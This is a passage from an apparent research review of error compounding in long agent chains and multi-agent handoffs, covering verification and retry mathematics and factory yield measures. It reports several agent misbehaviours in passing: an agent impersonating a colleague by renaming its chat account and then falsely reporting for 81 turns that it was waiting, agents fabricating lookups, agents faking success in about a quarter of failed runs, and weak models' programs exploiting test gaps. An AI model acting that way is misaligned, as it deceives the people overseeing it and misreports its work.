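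Reasoning models are still vulnerable to other kinds of error, including wrong drafts in their context. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models wrong draft solutions to the problem they had to solve and told them to check each draft first. On the harder questions from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong draft cut the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b from 52% to 18%, and that of Qwen3-32B from 65% to 41%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 89% to 88%, and Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 99%. Telling the open models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect.

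The difference between the two experiments probably comes from the kind of errors the models saw. In the running-total task, the errors were bare numbers from earlier turns. In the other experiment, the wrong drafts were complete arguments about the current problem, and the new solutions resembled them in structure. A fresh worker therefore gets a clean start only if it doesn't see the failed attempt.

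How often self-conditioning happens in ordinary agent work is uncertain. Sinha and colleagues read labeled failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something like it appeared in about 20% of those from GAIA (general assistance), 33% from WebShop (online shopping) and 48% from ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). They acknowledge that judging whether a step is correct in these tasks is subjective. Reading failed runs also cannot establish that earlier mistakes caused later ones.

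### How the type of task shapes the decay

Even for the same model, how quickly success falls as a task goes on depends on the type of task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* examined 10,664 runs by nine mostly older models on four synthetic tasks. Success fell most slowly when the strongest models had to follow one variable through a series of changes. It fell faster when models kept track of several account balances, and faster still when they applied a sequence of edits to a short text, where one early mistake makes everything after it wrong. It fell fastest when they had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at every link.

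The study reports that a geometric curve, which is the product rule with a constant step error rate, fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. This count overstates the evidence for a constant rate, because the only alternatives were a straight line and a sudden cliff. On the tool-calling task, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with eight links but only 13% with sixteen, where a constant error rate would give 76%. DeepSeek-V3 went from 67% to 27%, where a constant rate would give 45%. Each figure seems to rest on only about 15 runs, but the shortfall for Qwen2.5-72B is far too large to be due to chance.

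Accuracy per step also fell between the start and the end of long runs, which suggests that new errors become more likely as a run goes on. Some of the drop may be the effect of earlier errors, though, because agents rarely recovered after their first one.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows that the error rate can rise for one part of a step and not for another. Qwen3-8B, this time without reasoning, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record it had to update a counter, do a small sum and report whether it had seen the record's code before. Across 20 runs it never got the counter wrong. Errors in the sums and in copying the code stayed at roughly 0.4% to 0.5% per step, although the data do not rule out a modest rise. The error rate for recognizing repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% afterward.

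The extra errors came from codes that had appeared 150 or more records earlier, and from new codes that the model wrongly reported as old. It did not get worse at spotting codes from 5 or 40 records earlier. The hazard rose for the part of the work that relied on a growing history. In the invoice feature, checking whether a field name is already in use gets harder as the project grows, while formatting a date does not. A fresh worker would also find it harder to check field names, because it would still need the full list.

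### When a fresh context helps

Starting with an empty context has helped most clearly when the next step needs only a small, exact record of the work so far. The benefit is less consistent for stronger models.

When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in the context of Gemma3 12B, a small model working without reasoning, it stayed accurate for longer on the running-total task, and the shortest histories worked best. That task suits a shortened history because the latest total contains everything the model needs. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, by contrast, success fell more steeply as tasks got longer when agents had a shortened history and a carried-over summary of the state. The study concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, drives the decay. But shortening the history also removed the agents' record of their own work, so the result is better evidence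 that careless trimming is harmful than that a long context is harmless.

The carried-over record also has to be correct. Serval secretly raised the counter by ten partway through each run, and in all 20 runs the model went on counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. But a block of irrelevant text before every record made the counter fail in all 20 runs, although it never failed without that text.

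*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested fresh starts on larger reasoning models. The models had to follow a known strategy for a puzzle of swapping two rows of checkers, which takes 195 moves with 13 checkers on each side. Using a new call for every move, with only the current position as input, generally worked better than making many moves in one call. GPT-5.2 was an exception on the larger puzzles.

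The model's errors were concentrated in a few positions. On the 15-checker puzzle, it failed on some of them more than half the time when it was given them without any earlier moves, but it could get through some of the same positions after a series of correct moves. So a reset removes correct moves that can help a model as well as errors that can hurt it.

In a 2026 post about building complete applications with AI agents, an engineer at Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached its own estimate of its context limit. Summarizing the earlier conversation did not solve this. Clearing the context and starting a new agent with a written handoff did, but it used more tokens, took longer and made the software more complicated. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped ending early, so the engineer dropped the resets and let it work in one continuous session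 with automatic summaries. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the build into separate stages. This is one developer's experience and not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a newer model may not need the resets that an earlier one did.

The newest models still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tests whether models can write code for working 3D scenes, found that on one of its tasks, scores for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code tool fell to about a fifth of their short-task level when a scene had 13 stages. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's Codex. Because the long and short scenes were different tasks, these scores have the same ambiguity as METR's curves, and they do not show whether a fresh worker at stage seven would have done better.

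## How errors pass from one worker to the next

A new worker starts with an empty context, without the clutter of earlier work, but a mistake in the handoff looks like part of its task.

### The path of an error

Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy it and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

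The error began when the agent decided to rename the account instead of looking Alex up. It continued because the agent falsely believed it had asked Alex and ignored two observations that showed it had not. Returning to an earlier saved state would have erased this belief but would not have changed the account's name back.

In a chain, errors more often pass from one worker to the next through a file, a summary or an instruction. In the invoice feature, the third worker writes a query to match the format that drops the cents, and a later worker writes tests that expect whole numbers. The tests pass, so the error may go unnoticed until a customer's accountant finds it.

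Wang and colleagues had an AI model read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, most of them attempts at research questions, to measure how errors travel. In the 88 runs from the larger of two collections, the error typically entered 18% of the way through, and the wrong final output came about two-thirds of a run later. In between, agents reused the error a median of five times. The error commonly passed from one agent's belief into a message to another agent, and then into an action.

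Most of the errors started outside handoffs. In 42% of the runs, an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information, and in 26% an agent made something up, such as a lookup it had never done. In ten runs, though, the manager agent gave its team a garbled or different task, so the agents that produced the answer never received the original question.

Single coding agents show a similar delay. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models on command-line tasks, with human annotators deciding the final labels. The median failed run lasted 27 turns. Half of the runs had made the decisive error by turn 7, half were beyond recovery by about turn 12, and half showed no sign of trouble until about turn 16. In one run, GPT-5's command to enter a project folder failed on turn 2 without an error message. The agent built an entire website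 in the wrong place and did not discover the mistake until turn 23.

If each worker in a chain did ten such turns, the typical decisive error would come from the first worker and become visible during the second worker's run. By then the first worker would have ended, and the second might have no record of why the first made that choice.

### Evidence that goes unused

In 68 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 32 of those 68, the evidence was there when the error first appeared. Agents acted on the evidence in 7 runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

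Detection did not help much either. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and 34 runs included some response, usually a retry or a new plan. No response fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but still relied on the same false premise.

These figures probably understate how well agents repair errors, because the sample contains only failed runs. A run in which the agent used the evidence in time would probably have succeeded and been left out. Zhao and colleagues also studied 610 successful runs and found that the agent had recovered from at least one error in 71% of them. Warning signs appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to one in time in 92% of the successes and only 37% of the failures. Part of that difference may be because agents in the failed runs had little time to respond, since the median gap between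 the decisive error and the point of no return was one turn.

The tracing is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues do not report checking the AI's labels against human labels for the same questions. They did compare the starting points it identified with existing human labels for the decisive mistake, and the two were within one step of each other in 52 of 88 runs. In about 16 runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The traced error may not have been the only reason those runs failed.

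Wang and colleagues also judged which safeguards could have reached each error. An independent judge that read the unused evidence could have done so in 74% of runs, a task statement fixed at the start in 67%, and rechecking beliefs against the actual files or websites in 43%. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task brief or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. Nobody reran the tasks with these safeguards, so the percentages are upper limits on what they might achieve.

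Zhao and colleagues tested a second model as a monitor, which read each run up to a certain point and judged whether it was already beyond recovery. It caught 18% of such cases when it was given only the name of the task, and 29% when it was also given the main requirements. For errors in which the agent ignored a requirement, the share caught rose from 3% to 22%. A verifier in a chain therefore needs the original requirements as well as the work it is checking. It also can't rely on the worker's own report, because agents faked success in 26% of the failed runs, mostly once recovery was no longer possible.

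### Faults in the handoff itself

Cemri and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types, in a scheme called MAST. Five types concern the specification or design of the system, such as disobeying the task description or not knowing when to stop. Three concern checking: stopping too early, checking too little and checking wrongly. The other six arise between agents:

- restarting a conversation and losing its state
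- failing to ask for clarification
- drifting away from the task
- withholding information
- ignoring another agent's input
- acting against one's own stated reasoning

A MAST label describes a symptom, which can have several causes. Wang and colleagues gave 44 runs the label "incorrect verification". Of these, 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, 6 with a corrupted handoff, 4 with a misread observation and 2 with a defective brief. A stricter verifier would help with all of these only if it also checked the right things. Catching a fabrication requires checking where a claim came from, and catching a corrupted handoff requires comparing the task with what the user originally wanted.

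In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced faults into messages between agents. Some faults delayed or blocked a message, while others removed or changed part of its content. The experiment used 100 tasks, three models and three ways of arranging the agents, and the fault reached its target in 15,882 runs.

Incomplete messages were the hardest to notice. Among failures with full detection records, 76% of those caused by missing content gave no immediate signal, compared with 26% for altered content. When the message carrying a worker's evidence never arrived, no failures were silent. Software can easily detect that an expected message is missing, but a message that lacks one paragraph still looks valid.

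The arrangement of the agents mattered far more than the choice of model. When a fault was present, runs succeeded about 3% of the time if all the evidence followed a single path, and 53% of the time if a second path took the worker's evidence directly to the agent making the final decision. This advantage is largely due to the experiment's design, because the faults never affected the second path, but it still shows how much redundancy in a handoff can help. Switching from one path to two recovered 19% to 27% of failures, while switching models recovered less than 5%, because a better model cannot use information that never reaches it.

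Agents could also recover by looking again. On website administration tasks with one of the models, 110 runs lost an observation partway through. In 82 of these, the agent later received another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The 28 runs without another table all failed.

The failure rates in this experiment are higher than they would be under ordinary grading because some tasks required the supporting evidence as well as the right answer. At least one run failed even though its answer was correct. For the invoice feature, the sensible precaution is to give each worker the original requirements along with the previous worker's note.

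A second source helps only if the receiving agent gives it proper weight. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,211 failed runs in which agents exchanged answers over several rounds. Poor correction and poor group decisions accounted for more failures than isolated mistakes in the first round. Many problems appeared only after agents had seen each other's answers, and sometimes the group suppressed a correct minority answer.

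### What summaries and briefs lose

A handoff can leave out something important even when what it passes on is undamaged. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) models a job that needs N separate findings, such as facts from different sources. Workers at the bottom collect the findings, and workers above them summarize what they receive, with k tiers of summaries. When k = 1, a single agent collects everything and writes the answer.

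Suppose a worker that receives b items keeps each one with probability C × b^(−δ). Here C is the chance that a lone item survives one summary, and δ measures how quickly retention falls as more items compete for space. If the tiers divide the work evenly, each worker receives b = N^(1/k) items. A finding has to survive k summaries, so it reaches the top with probability Cᵏ × N^(−δ). Each extra tier also needs a brief from the worker above, which the worker below follows correctly with probability μ. The expected number of findings that reach the final answer is then

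Y = Cᵏ × μᵏ⁻¹ × N^(1−δ)

The last factor doesn't depend on the number of tiers. Giving each worker a smaller share therefore doesn't recover what a crowded context loses, because the smaller losses at each tier multiply to the same total. The paper estimates δ at 0.34, C at 0.57 and μ at 0.94. Each added tier multiplies the result by Cμ, so it keeps only about 54% of the findings.

The benefit of splitting is that fewer items enter the top worker's context, which lasts for the whole job. If each item that enters is wrong with probability w, that context stays free of errors with probability

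(1 − w)^(N^(1/k))

The table applies both formulas to 100 findings, with w = 2%.

| Tiers of summaries | Findings that reach the answer | Chance that the top context has no errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (single agent) | 12 | 13% |
| 2 | 6 | 82% |
| 3 | 3 | 91% |

The last column generously assumes that a summary of ten findings has the same 2% chance of being wrong as a single finding. If one wrong finding were enough to make a summary wrong, each summary would be wrong 18% of the time, and the top context would be free of errors 13% of the time, the same as with a single agent. Splitting the work protects the top worker only from errors that the lower workers correct, leave out or keep in their own working notes. The errors that Wang and colleagues traced often passed from agent to agent. Rong He also concedes that counting any wrong item as a total failure is too harsh.

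The constants are also poorly supported, and all of them come from this one author's analysis. The 57% comes from 550 web searches that each returned exactly one result. A result counted as kept if the same agent's next turn named its address or the distinctive words of its title. No second worker was involved, and a useless result that the agent rightly ignored counted as a loss. A summary written for another worker could keep much more or much less.

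C and δ also come from different measurements. The estimate of δ is based on whether an agent ever used a source later in its research. When the paper measured use only at the next turn, agents named about a third of the results whether they had received 5 or 41. The formula predicts 16% for a batch of 41, about half the observed share. If workers can summarize batches up to a certain size with almost no loss, as the paper acknowledges, tiers of that size lose little information and the argument against splitting no longer holds.

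The figure for briefs comes from MAST's published data. At least one of the six kinds of failure between agents occurred in 53% of its 1,642 runs. To turn this into a rate per brief, Rong He fitted a curve to 1,012 of the runs and found that about one brief in sixteen goes off target. Only two of the five agent frameworks in this sample varied enough in the number of handoffs to inform the estimate, and the trend was statistically clear in only one of them. Runs that go wrong also tend to produce extra handoffs, which makes each handoff look riskier than it is.

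The estimate depends just as much on what counts as a failure. If only drifting off task and ignoring another agent's input count, it drops to about one brief in 43. The twenty workers on the invoice feature need 19 handoffs. If every off-target brief spoiled the job, all 19 would succeed 30% of the time at the higher rate and 64% at the lower one, not counting the workers' own mistakes. The higher rate is also about enough to cancel the advantage of eight fresh workers over a single agent at κ = 1.5.

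Splitting a job among agents can still save money. A single agent rereads its growing context, so its cost rises faster than the number of findings. In records of real coding sessions, one delegation added about 7,700 characters of briefs and reports. From these costs and the estimated losses, Rong He calculates that two tiers deliver more findings than one for the same money once a job needs more than about 400 findings.

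### What coordination costs

The largest controlled comparison of agent teams gives less discouraging results than the formula for lost findings, but they vary greatly between tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system combines their outputs. A centralized team has an orchestrator that assigns and checks the work. In a decentralized team, the agents debate with each other, and a hybrid team has both an orchestrator and direct exchanges between agents. The revised 2026 version covers 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark, with the same tools and matched computing budgets.

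Across all six benchmarks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero, but results varied by task. On financial analysis, a centralized team scored 63% and a single agent 35%, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent on the team could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. On PlanCraft, which involves planning how to craft items in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. An independent team scored 17% and the single agent 57%, a relative loss of 70%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the ingredients and craft the item in three turns. A centralized team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to checking an inventory that every agent could already see.

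| System | Average success | Extra turns | Trace-level error amplification | Task failures relative to a single agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 46.6% | none | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Kim and colleagues describe the overhead of 58% to 515% as extra tokens, but the figures match the increase in turns, and they also say that every system had the same token budget. A single agent took about 7 turns per task and a hybrid team about 44. With an average budget of 4,800 tokens, the single agent had roughly 670 tokens per turn and the hybrid team 110. Much of the coordination overhead in this experiment was therefore a loss of tokens for reasoning in each turn.

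The amplification figure of 17.2 for independent teams is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the agents' records. It does not mean that these teams failed 17 times as often as a single agent. The estimate was lower, at 4.4, for teams with an orchestrator that checked the work. The last column of the table divides each team's failure rate by the single agent's. The paper gives this task-level ratio as about 1.1 to 1.3, but its own average success rates give 0.98 to 1.18.

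Amplification also did not predict performance by itself in the paper's regression (p = 0.658). It was associated with lower scores only where a single agent already did well (p = 0.022). This is weak evidence that amplification is harmless, because the regression had only five amplification values, one for each kind of system across all benchmarks. With so few values, the regression could hardly separate amplification from the other differences between the systems.

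Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The regression term that tests this was significant at first (p = 0.004), but not after correcting for similarity among results from the same benchmark (p = 0.105). The rule did hold in 94% of cases on the two benchmarks that the revision added.

PlanCraft is the most like a chain of the six benchmarks, because each action depends on the one before. But its tasks are short enough for one agent to handle easily, so dividing them adds handoffs without sparing any worker a long job.

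## Checking each step and retrying failures

The most direct way to keep an error from reaching the next worker is to check every step before passing it on. If the verifier rejects a result, a fresh worker repeats the step from the same input until the verifier accepts. In the invoice feature, a test might run the third worker's database query on a few known customers before the fourth worker receives it. How much this helps depends on how often the verifier is wrong and whether a second attempt has a real chance of going better than the first.

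### The check-and-retry rule

A verifier has two error rates. The *false-accept rate*, a, is the share of wrong work that it accepts, and the *false-reject rate*, r, is the share of correct work that it rejects. If the input to a step is correct, an attempt at that step can end in three ways. The verifier accepts wrong work with probability εa and accepts correct work with probability (1 − ε)(1 − r). Otherwise it rejects the work, and the next attempt has the same probabilities.

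Only accepted work reaches the next worker, so the chance that an accepted step is wrong is

q = εa / (εa + (1 − ε)(1 − r))

The denominator is the chance that an attempt ends in acceptance. The average number of attempts per step is therefore

1 / (εa + (1 − ε)(1 − r))

and the chain comes out right with probability

P(all n steps right) = (1 − q)ⁿ

If doing a step takes one unit of resources and checking it takes c units, each attempt takes 1 + c units, and multiplying that by the number of attempts gives the total for the step. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves these formulas, along with versions for several checks per step and for a limited number of retries.

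With a perfect verifier, a is zero, so q is also zero. A chain of any length then comes out right, and the work required grows only in proportion to its length. With any other verifier, the chance of a correct result still decays exponentially as the chain gets longer, but at the rate q instead of ε.

### A chain of 100 steps

If the step error rate is 5%, the false-accept rate 10% and the false-reject rate 5%, workers get 50 of every 1,000 attempts wrong, and the verifier accepts 5 of those. It also accepts about 903 of the 950 correct results. So 5 of every 908 accepted results are wrong, or 0.55%.

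The two verifier error rates are illustrative, but the other numbers are realistic. Zhao, Guo and colleagues measured a step error rate of 4.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chains of modular arithmetic with very large numbers. Checking a step with a yes or no took the model 0.874 times as many tokens as doing the step. The table uses that ratio and assumes that the system accepts a step only if it passes every check, and that the checks err independently.

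| Checks per step | Accepted steps that are wrong | Success over 100 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% | Cost per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5% | 0.6% | 14 steps | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.55% | 58% | 125 steps | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.058% | 94% | about 1,190 steps | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.006% | 99.4% | about 11,300 steps | 4.4 |

Each check multiplies the odds that an accepted step is wrong by a/(1 − r), here about 0.105. A chain ten times as long therefore needs roughly one more check per step to stay as reliable. With three checks per step, the chance that every accepted step is correct is 94% over 1,000 steps, and with four it is 94% over 10,000. Checking does not help if a verifier passes wrong work as often as right work, because a/(1 − r) then equals 1 and the odds do not change.

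Most of the extra work comes from the checks themselves, because with one check per step, each step takes only 1.10 attempts on average. If the check were a test that took almost no work to run, two checks would raise the work per step to only 1.17 units. Checking less often would also reduce the work.

False accepts lower the success rate far more than false rejects do. If the verifier in this example never rejected correct work, one check per step would give a success rate of 59% instead of 58%. Halving the false-accept rate to 5% would raise the success rate from 58% to 76%. A 90% success rate with one check per step would require the verifier to accept at most 1.9% of wrong work in a chain of 100 steps, and 0.19% in a chain of 1,000.

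Real systems also limit the number of attempts. If the system allows three attempts and keeps the last one when the verifier rejects them all, the chain of 100 succeeds 55% of the time, almost as often as with no limit. With two attempts, it succeeds 38% of the time.

### When a second check adds nothing

The success rate rises from 58% to 94% only if the second check's errors are independent of the first's. If both checks accept and reject the same outputs, the success rate stays at 58% and the cost still rises to 3.0 units per step. Asking the same model the same question twice could come close to this.

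Partial overlap is more likely. Suppose 5% of wrong results fall in a blind spot, where the verifier always accepts them, and it accepts the other wrong results about 5% of the time. The overall false-accept rate is still 10%, so one check still gives 58%. A second check now raises that to only 74%. A third doesn't help, because it can't catch errors in the blind spot and it rejects more correct work, which gives the worker more chances to make an error that always passes.

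Some evidence suggests that real verifiers behave like this. Zhao, Guo and colleagues found that their verifier's acceptance rate varied with the kind of result it checked, and that it accepted the model's natural mistakes at a different rate from mistakes the researchers had made by corrupting results. A company that measures a false-accept rate by planting errors in its own code may therefore get a figure that doesn't hold for its workers' real mistakes.

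### Steps that fail every time

The rule also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. A retry should at least start without the rejected attempt in its context, because reasoning models tend to repeat the structure of a wrong draft. Even then, retrying doesn't help if the step is too hard for the worker.

Suppose the 5% error rate arises because workers always fail on one hard step in twenty and never fail on the others. On a hard step, the worker retries until the verifier wrongly accepts an attempt, which takes ten attempts on average. Every hard step still ends up wrong, so the chain of 100 steps succeeds 0.6% of the time, the same as without checks. It now uses 2.8 units per step instead of 1.

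A limit on retries is much more useful here, provided that the system stops at the limit and sends the step to a stronger model or a person. With three attempts, 27% of the hard steps still wrongly pass the check, but the chain stops at the other 73%.

Many failures by AI agents seem to be repeatable in this way, at least for whole tasks. In 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that further runs of the same task provide partly redundant information, and their preferred statistical model gives such runs less weight.

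Retries could still help on some of the 83% of tasks with unanimous results. Some of these tasks passed on every run and need no retry. Others failed on every run, but an agent with a 10% chance of success on a task will fail six times in a row about half the time, and with a good verifier and more retries it would eventually succeed.

### At least one success, or success every time

Evaluations summarize repeated runs in two ways with confusingly similar names. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k do. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others,

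pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Pass@k is the success rate of retrying a task up to k times with a perfect verifier. Pass^k is the probability that all k runs of the same task succeed without a verifier.

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. An agent with a 50% chance on every task has a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%. If another agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, both figures are 50%. Retries would nearly double the first agent's success rate but wouldn't help the second. Variation in difficulty between tasks raises pass^k and lowers pass@k relative to what the average would predict. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the measured pass^k with the k-th power of the average, and treating a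 large gap as a warning that repeated runs are not independent trials.

Putting a task's observed success rate into the formula for pass@k gives a biased estimate when there are few runs. The standard correction, which *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) sets out, averages over all the ways of picking k of the N runs. With C successes,

pass@k ≈ 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

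If an agent succeeds in two of five runs, its estimated pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. The simple formula would give 64%.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton study by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), measured how consistent agents are. They ran 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each of 165 general-assistant questions from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. All the models had low consistency. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so again, so their pass^k scores were lower than their pass@k scores. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways of solving a task.

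This study's consistency score is harsh. It averages (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that solves a task four times out of five scores only 0.36 on that task. The study also used just two benchmarks, with one agent setup for each.

An agent that scores low because it fails at random is a poor choice for unsupervised work, but retries can help it in a chain that checks each step. Retries do not help an agent that fails consistently.

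*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, 20 times each. GPT-5.2 solved 44 of them every time, 77 never, and the other 386 only some of the time. Its average success rate was 46%, but a perfect verifier and up to 20 attempts per task would have raised that to 85%. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once but only 18% on all 20 attempts.

GPT-6 Astra was much more predictable. It succeeded in 58% of its runs, and its pass^20 was 47%. If its chance of success had been 58% on every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.002%, so it must have solved many tasks nearly every time. The pass^20 figures are slightly high, because a task solved 19 times out of 20 counts as about a third of a success. GPT-5.2, for example, has a pass^20 of 11.75% but solved only 8.7% of the tasks in all 20 runs.

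Retries help less on harder tasks. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted each of a set of operations research problems three times. It solved 11 of the 34 hard problems at least once, but only one of them all three times. It failed all three attempts on the other 23, so two retries would not have helped with those.

Requiring repeated success also shortens the time horizon. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's runs, which found the task length at which agents have a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four runs. This was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If agents either always or never solved a given task, the two horizons would be equal. In Zhao's model, a constant hazard within each task would make them differ by a factor of four.

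### Resampling against weak tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed why a weak, cheap model often can't match a strong one by generating solutions until one passes a set of tests. Some researchers at the time hoped it could. Stroebl et al. used the original tests from two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, as the verifier. They then ran a much more thorough set of tests to find out which of the accepted programs were correct.

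Retrying gives a model more chances to get work accepted, but it doesn't make accepted work more likely to be right. If a share q of accepted work is wrong, accuracy can't rise above 1 − q, no matter how many times the model retries. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. Even with unlimited retries, several of these models could not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

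Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. The formula for q predicts much the same pattern without assuming this. If a test suite passes 10% of every model's wrong programs and all of its right ones, 1.1% of the accepted programs will be wrong for a model with a 10% error rate, compared with 13% for a model with a 60% error rate.

They also calculated how many attempts to allow when a wrong program does harm. A right program earned one point, and an accepted wrong one lost up to eight. With a loss of four points, another attempt is worthwhile only if fewer than one in five of the programs accepted on that attempt are wrong. The best limit at that loss was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested, even when computing was free. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because models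 solved the easy problems early, leaving the problems on which they were most likely to pass by luck. A chain that retries an impossible step until the verifier wrongly accepts it is a more extreme case of the same problem.

These results come from models that are now old, and a subset of problems with poor tests caused most of the effect. The ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any model, but better tests raise it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same link between a model's accuracy and its false positives on three programming benchmarks. It estimates from a small pilot how correlated the errors are, then uses that estimate to forecast the ceiling and decide how to split resources between new attempts and checks.

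Later work has looked for better ways to use an imperfect verifier. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) concentrates attempts on inputs that the model has a reasonable chance of solving. This saves more computation than the number of attempts suggests, because wrong answers were longer than right ones in every workload it tested. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) lets the generator return to earlier steps, which can keep the verifier's errors from accumulating over a long sequence, but the method's running time grows with the square of the sequence's length.

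### A test on chained mathematics problems

Zhao, Guo and colleagues tested step-by-step checking on GPT-6 Astra in October 2026. They first confirmed that the product rule works for unchecked chains of sixteen arithmetic steps. At the measured error rate of 4.9% per step, the rule predicts that 45% of chains will succeed, and 51 of 100 did.

The main test used school competition problems from the MATH benchmark, linked into chains of sixteen so that each problem needed the answer to the one before. There were 70 chains, and the model attempted them in several ways:

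| Method | Final answer right | All sixteen answers right | Input tokens per chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One call for the whole chain | 65 of 70 | 64 of 70 | 1,311 |
| One problem at a time, with the full history | 67 of 70 | 65 of 70 | 35,124 |
| One problem at a time, with only what it needs, and a check | 70 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 3,217 |

The checked chains did best, but only slightly, with 70 right final answers against 65. If the two methods were equally reliable, all five differing chains would favor the same method one time in sixteen, so chance could easily explain the result. The gap is six if we count only chains with every answer right, and a split that one-sided would happen by chance one time in 32. The comparison with the full-history method rests on just three final answers.

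The comparison also doesn't isolate the verifier's effect, because the checked method gave the model shorter inputs and one problem at a time. That method used about two and a half times as many input tokens in total as the single call.

The chains were also too easy to show much about the benefit of checking. A single call got all sixteen answers right 91% of the time, or an error rate of about 0.6% per problem. At that rate, a chain of 100 problems would succeed 57% of the time, and the benefit of checking would be much easier to see. It is uncertain how well the checked method would do at that length. It made no mistakes in 1,120 problems, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.27% per problem, in which case a chain of 100 would succeed only about three-quarters of the time.

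## Rolled throughput yield and the placement of inspections in factories

Checking every step of a chain can cost more than doing the steps. Manufacturers have the same problem, and since the 1960s operations researchers have worked out which stages of a production line are worth inspecting. Quality engineers also have a measure of how much repair work a line needs.

### Yield with and without repairs

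The *first-pass yield* of a stage is the share of units that come out right without repair. The *final yield* is the share of units that leave the process in good condition, repaired or not. *Rolled throughput yield* is the product of the first-pass yields of all the stages. ISSSP, a society of quality practitioners, defines it as the probability that the process produces a good unit the first time through.

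Ten stages that each have a first-pass yield of 95% have a rolled throughput yield of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If inspectors catch every defect and every repair works, the final yield is 100%, but for every 100 units, about 40 need at least one repair and the factory makes about 50 repairs. In a purchase-order example from Dummies, the last of five steps is a final check with a yield of 90%, yet only 51.8% of orders get through all five steps without rework or scrap.

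Engineers call this repair work the *hidden factory*, because the final yield does not show it. *How Much Does Rework Repair Really Cost* gives an example in which a unit costs $75 to make and 25 of every 100 units fail. Each failed unit takes three more hours of work at $20 an hour, which raises the average cost to $90. Ten of the 25 are scrapped anyway, so each of the 90 good units costs $100.

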